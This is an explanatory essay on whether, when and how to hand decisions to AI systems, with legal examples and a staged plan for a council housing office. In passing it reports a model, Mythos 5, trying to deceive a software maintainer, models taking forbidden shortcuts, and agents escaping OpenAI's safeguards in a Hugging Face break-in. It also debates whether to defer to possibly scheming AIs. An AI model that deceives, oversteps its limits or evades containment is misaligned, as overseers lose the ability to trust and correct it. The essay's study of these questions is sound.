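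The change need not be bad or leave a single ruler in charge, since a well-informed democracy could do the steering. But it would matter a great deal whose values were guiding decisions when the change happened. If AI systems were already making most of the important decisions, those values might be the AI systems' own, or whatever values had helped AI-run businesses beat their competitors. Such competition could also delay the change by leaving everyone too little room to pursue anything except growth.

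The best reply is that delegation is usually temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, but must be able to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI systems work. The paper separates how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will lose it for good. If people's influence fell from 0.9 to 0.3 for five years and then recovered, those years would be bad, but the loss would not be permanent. On this view, the existential danger begins when people can no longer revise the arrangements, not merely when an AI system does a job that people used to do.

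This is a good answer to the claim that every new use of AI is irreversible. But people may lose the ability to change an arrangement even if they keep the right to. The council can cancel its software contract with three months' notice. If by then it had dismissed its letting officers and stopped updating the old waiting list, families could wait a year while it relearned how to let flats, and the councillors might well decide to renew the contract.

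## Whether, when and how to hand decisions over

A council that can't let flats without its software has handed over its decisions, even if it can cancel the software contract. It may have done this without ever discussing it. People take three main positions on handing decisions over to AI systems. Some want humans to keep all the important ones. Others would give most of them to AI once the systems are good enough. A third group would hand over a limited set and make sure that people could take them back.

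### Keeping the important decisions for people

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, says that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). In an interview with Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that most people also want an AI system that does what they tell it to do. But he doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. It would be like a fern trying to control General Motors. If he is right, people who want to keep making the important decisions also have to limit how capable their AI systems become.

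Supporters of this position need not claim that people decide better. A reader commenting at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quoted Zhuangzi's remark that the marsh pheasant walks ten steps for each peck of food and a hundred for a drink, but would still rather not live in a cage. Other supporters care most about accountability. Blycha and colleagues report that the states in a UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

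Some legislators have written this position into law, though they differ about what the person must do. McNerney's bill, SB 947, became law in California on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers, including public ones, may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

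This demands more than a veto, because a manager who lets every recommendation through has corroborated nothing. But the statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might say that its manager mostly relied on two emails she read after seeing the software's score. The law is also narrow. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a bill vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions and nearly every other employment decision. SB 947 would stop a Californian council from letting software sack its housing official, but it would not protect the families on the housing waiting list. A separate new law, AB 1979, stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

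Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people like those families a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. The exceptions are narrower if the decision uses health data, as the housing office's medical points do. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The article may therefore still cover a council whose official signs whatever the software recommends. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the new rules still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

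Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design these so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting its output too much, override the output and stop the system. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, which probably covers allocating public housing. Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

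An official can have every power that Article 14 requires and never use any of them. California's duty to corroborate comes closer to requiring actual judgement, but a court would still need evidence of what the reviewer did. A record of what she decided before seeing the software's recommendation would be much better evidence than her signature.

### Giving most decisions to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for Forethought, takes the opposite position and argues in detail that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger. The systems he describes would study moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than simply apply the values people have now. They would follow objective moral truths if there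 are any, and otherwise look for a reasonable compromise between human values.

He explains the compromise with an imaginary parliament. Suppose that after careful reflection half of humanity would want to maximise total welfare, 30% would care only about making particular people better off, and 20% would count an extra life as good only if it was happy enough. The AI systems would then decide as though supporters of these views held 50%, 30% and 20% of the seats.

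Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only after the systems had met six conditions.

| Condition | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, either from good behaviour when they could gain by misbehaving or from examining their internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that professional philosophers rate above that of the best humans |
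| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising their values as evidence and arguments change |
| Coherence | Fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current models lack |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and immense superiority to people before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | A record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, then a period in which people make major decisions mostly in consultation with AI |

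He doesn't expect a single dramatic transfer. People might give political rights to conscious AI systems, which could become so numerous that they cast most of the votes. Or rival groups might agree to let impartial AI systems decide, because each group believes that moral reflection would prove it right.

Someone could accept all this as a conditional claim and still think nobody will ever know whether the conditions hold. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for example, doubt that alignment will succeed, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. Bentham's Bulldog replies that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. That answers the claim that handover could never be justified, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide sooner.

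### Whether AIs would be more virtuous and competent

Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution did not select humans for goodness, whereas developers can aim directly to make AI systems virtuous. He finds current models friendlier and more reasonable than most people, and would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. AI systems could also think faster than any human committee, which would matter if technology were changing very quickly.

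The evidence about virtue comes mostly from conversations, where a model gives up nothing by being reasonable. Models have behaved less well when a rule got in the way of finishing a task. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer, and some models took forbidden shortcuts in the experiment with office tasks. These results show that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of good conduct. They don't show that people are better, since people also behave badly under pressure.

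Philosophical ability is even harder to assess. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates. He gives about 60% odds that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and that developers use the grades to train better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. This might work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write.

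In an interview with Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Mistakes could accumulate: if each generation had a 90% chance of telling a real improvement from one that merely sounded better, ten generations in a row would all judge correctly only about 35% of the time. Graders could catch some earlier mistakes, but they would have learned their standards from the systems that built them.

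The other main proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems the moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this could fail if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions. In that case, a system might forecast elections very well without knowing whether insects matter morally.

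A reader of the original essay asked why an AI system aligned with human values would ever endorse the moral truth if the two differ a lot. Bentham's Bulldog wants systems aimed at the good itself, which avoids this problem but makes alignment harder to verify. If such a system recommended something that horrified nearly everyone, it might have discovered that we were wrong, or it might be misaligned. We would expect people to be horrified in both cases, so their horror wouldn't help us tell which was true.

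Developers may still want to build AI systems that are good at philosophy. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. Even the housing software has to decide how to compare illness with overcrowding when the policy doesn't specify how.

### Whether good decisions matter more than who makes them

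Handing over most decisions would leave people with much less political power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already let elected representatives decide for us, that hardly anyone objects to children not voting, and that nobody thinks uninformed voters should choose which cancer treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because of its results.

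He also appeals to the number of beings affected. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and thinks people may neglect these minds' interests, as they have neglected those of animals. If AI systems would treat digital minds better, handing decisions over might benefit billions of them for every person who lost a say. He would also offer people a deal that let them keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

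The comparison with representatives leaves out that voters can remove them at the next election. A representative who couldn't be removed would be much more like a king. Children, similarly, get the vote when they grow up. So these examples support handing over decisions when there is a way to end the arrangement, and Bentham's Bulldog does want an early handover to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. The examples give much less support to a permanent handover.

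The argument from numbers would also support a coup by a small group of exceptionally virtuous people, if they would treat future minds better than voters would. Most of us would oppose the coup, partly because many groups believe this about themselves and nearly all of them are wrong. Spreading power widely protects us against trusting the wrong rulers, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to value democracy.

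Several commenters at Forethought worried about who would control the AI systems. One argued that companies and states can rewrite an AI system's whole character, which they can't do to a human politician. If digital minds could vote, the powerful could produce as many loyal voters as they liked. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he favours handing decisions over only to virtuous systems, and captured ones wouldn't be virtuous. The commenter replied that their owner could keep them virtuous until they had power and then change them.

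The essay suggests that governments could build the systems through an international project, or act only on plans that AI systems from several rival companies all endorsed, with outside investigators checking for collusion. These measures would make it harder to install a corrupt system, but the commenter's objection is about what happens after a system is installed. To meet it, someone would have to guard the means of changing the systems for as long as the systems ruled.

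Another commenter separated political power from control over one's own life. Most people have almost no influence on their government, yet they choose their work and their friends. They might have more of this personal freedom under a benevolent AI ruler than they have now. This weakens the claim that handing over government would destroy human autonomy, but only while the ruler stayed benevolent.

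### Whether human control is the worse default

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are very unlikely to bring about anything close to the best future. Nearly every past society did things that now seem appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He doubts that advice would be enough to fix this, because people often ignore moral arguments they find strange or inconvenient. He expects most of us would ignore a superintelligent adviser who told us that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important.

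He also argues that the future won't keep our values, whatever we do. Locking them in would preserve our mistakes, just as the ancient Egyptians would have preserved theirs by locking in their values. Otherwise our values will drift, probably towards whatever spreads most easily. He would rather have them change through careful reflection.

The historical argument is strong evidence that we are making serious mistakes, but weaker evidence about how to correct them. Societies came to reject slavery and the subjection of women partly because enslaved people and women fought for a say. That history supports giving a say to whoever we are now ignoring, perhaps including digital minds, more than it supports relying on a wise ruler to correct our mistakes.

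Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over superintelligent decisions to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen play worse. But chess players agree about what counts as winning, whereas a family and a housing officer may disagree about what makes a good allocation even when both know all the facts. A veto limited to irreversible steps would also interfere with far fewer good decisions.

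On his estimates, even a very risky immediate handover could be better than permanent human control. He guesses that a world built on a compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world left to drift under human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, the human-run one is then worth less than 1. If an immediate handover had a 5% chance of reaching the best world and otherwise left nothing of value, its expected value would be 5.

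That is a reason to rush only if we must choose now. If several decades of testing raised the chance of success from 5% to 50%, waiting would add 45 points, minus whatever went wrong in the meantime. So even on these figures, there could be a strong case for waiting as well as a case for handing over eventually. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, though he worries that attempts to prevent handover in the short term could stop it from ever happening.

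### Handing over by stages

The third position separates decisions that AI systems might have to make soon from those that can wait. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the goal as having AI systems deal with the risks from powerful AI, and perhaps other urgent dangers, while people keep their options open. People would still make long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

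The deference described in the Redwood post is close to a complete handover of decisions about safety at an AI company, its author says in a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*. He thinks such a handover can go well only if the AI systems are wise and competent even at open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, such as choosing the company's safety strategy. They must also really try to do those tasks well, and they must not seek power for themselves. He suspects that the first two requirements will be harder to meet than the third.

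The staged approach depends on telling urgent decisions apart from decisions about values, but many decisions are both. An AI system that slowed down a dangerous arms race would also affect which countries were powerful afterwards. The housing software might respond to a sudden rise in homeless families by filling every large flat in a week, which would settle where their children went to school for years. A stage should therefore be defined partly by what people could still change at the end of it.

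### Trust too early, decisions too late

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that most people in charge of powerful AI programmes will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. They may let AI systems automate AI research and join military operations before the evidence rules out that the systems are secretly plotting against them. They may then insist on a human in the loop long after the human has become mostly a source of delay. For a while, the systems would be powerful enough to take over, but people would not benefit from the systems' judgement on other problems.

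The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the first half of this prediction. OpenAI's safeguards could not contain the agents it was testing, so outsiders' safety already depended partly on what the agents chose to do. But this was a single incident, on a much smaller scale than the draft predicts.

Handing over trust early isn't always a mistake, though. The draft allows that it may be the least bad option when an arms race is about to become a war, or when two countries need a treaty enforced and neither believes the other's promises. The Redwood post goes further, arguing that it could be right to give up control even with a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Another participant urged against making this seem normal. Both have a point. The alternatives may be worse, but a company that simply wanted to beat its rivals would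 also say so.

The second half of the prediction is more doubtful. The AI Futures Project admits that keeping decisions for longer could be sensible, because a perfectly honest AI system may still have different goals from the people it serves. In ordinary work, people may also stop making decisions long before they formally give them up, so the practice could change too early even if the rules change too late. Users already send chatbots' words to their partners unchanged, and an official can stop judging cases years before anyone abolishes her veto.

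The prediction would also be hard to disprove. One critic of the draft doubted that anyone will make a decision that feels like handing over trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how concentrated power is in one AI system. Those are better questions for a plan because people can check the answers.

### Registering AI agents

A transition plan has to specify which system is receiving the decisions and who is accountable for it. Outsiders such as landlords or applicants need this information too, because they may have no other way to find out who is accountable for an AI agent. Several writers have therefore proposed registers, and Blycha and colleagues compare these with their own.

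Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration for AI agents, modelled on company law. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level also records the agent's purpose, how autonomous it is, what data it may use and who is responsible for deploying it. To encourage registration, this level gives the deployer some legal protection. At the full level, the deployer also posts a bond and accepts a procedure for settling disputes. Avishka Wickramaratna would attach permissions to each registered agent, including a spending limit, rules about delegating to others and an expiry date.

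Governments have started on parts of this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of listed high-risk systems to register them in a public database before selling them or putting them into service. Estonia is testing digital identities for AI agents, and a draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would let officials link software to its owner's identity. Blycha and colleagues point out that the EU database records a system and its provider but does not make the system behave as registered, and that it probably misses most AI agents. They would make registration a condition of deployment from the start, because every unregistered agent already in use makes the register less complete.

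A council can't tell from a register of agents whether it should hand over any decisions, and the people with the most to hide have the least reason to register. The register would work best if banks, landlords and clinics refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### A plan for the housing office

The rest of the plan depends on how the council has divided up the work. It could hand over the planning but not the signing tool, or hand over both and keep control of the policy. It also has to decide what evidence would justify each step, how to reverse it, who would still know how to do the job, and who covers the losses from mistakes in the meantime.

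Here is one such plan, for an office that lets about 600 flats a year.

| What the plan must settle | Stage 1: the software advises | Stage 2: the software signs routine leases |
|---|---|---|
| Which component | Planning only. It gathers evidence and recommends a tenant | Planning and signing. People keep the policy and any case it doesn't clearly cover |
| To whom | One tested version, with a named official who answers for it | The same version. A new model or tool goes back to stage 1 |
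| Evidence needed to begin | No serious error in 300 old cases, including rare ones | Six months in which experienced officers, not knowing who made each choice, judge the software's picks in disputed cases at least as good as the officials' |
| Power to reverse | Officials can ignore any recommendation | Leases take effect after seven days. Any of three officials can switch off the signing tool. Permission ends after a year unless councillors renew it |
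| Who stays competent | Officials decide each case before they see the recommendation | Officials let one flat in ten themselves, from start to finish. The office works without the software for one week every three months |
| Who is liable | The council, as for any decision by its staff | The council compensates the applicant first, then recovers the supplier's share under the contract |

Even if the software passes the first test, making no serious errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). With 600 lettings a year, that would put about six families in seriously unsuitable homes annually. The officials may do worse, but the council can only know that by testing them the same way.

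Officials handle the whole process of letting some flats because judging cases, even without help, doesn't give them practice at tracking down a missing doctor's letter or thinking of a flat that nobody has suggested.

The seven-day wait gives turned-down applicants time to object before another family moves in. It will annoy people who urgently need a home, so the council might let an official waive it for a family with nowhere to sleep. If the official starts waiving it for everyone, the council will have lost the safeguard without voting to remove it.

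The yearly vote is probably the weakest part of the plan. After a year of quick lettings, councillors will be inclined to renew without much discussion. They should at least see the results of the weeks without the software. Suppose the office normally lets twelve flats a week, but without the software it managed nine in March and only three in December. The office is then losing its ability to take the work back, and councillors can still hire and train people before that ability is gone.
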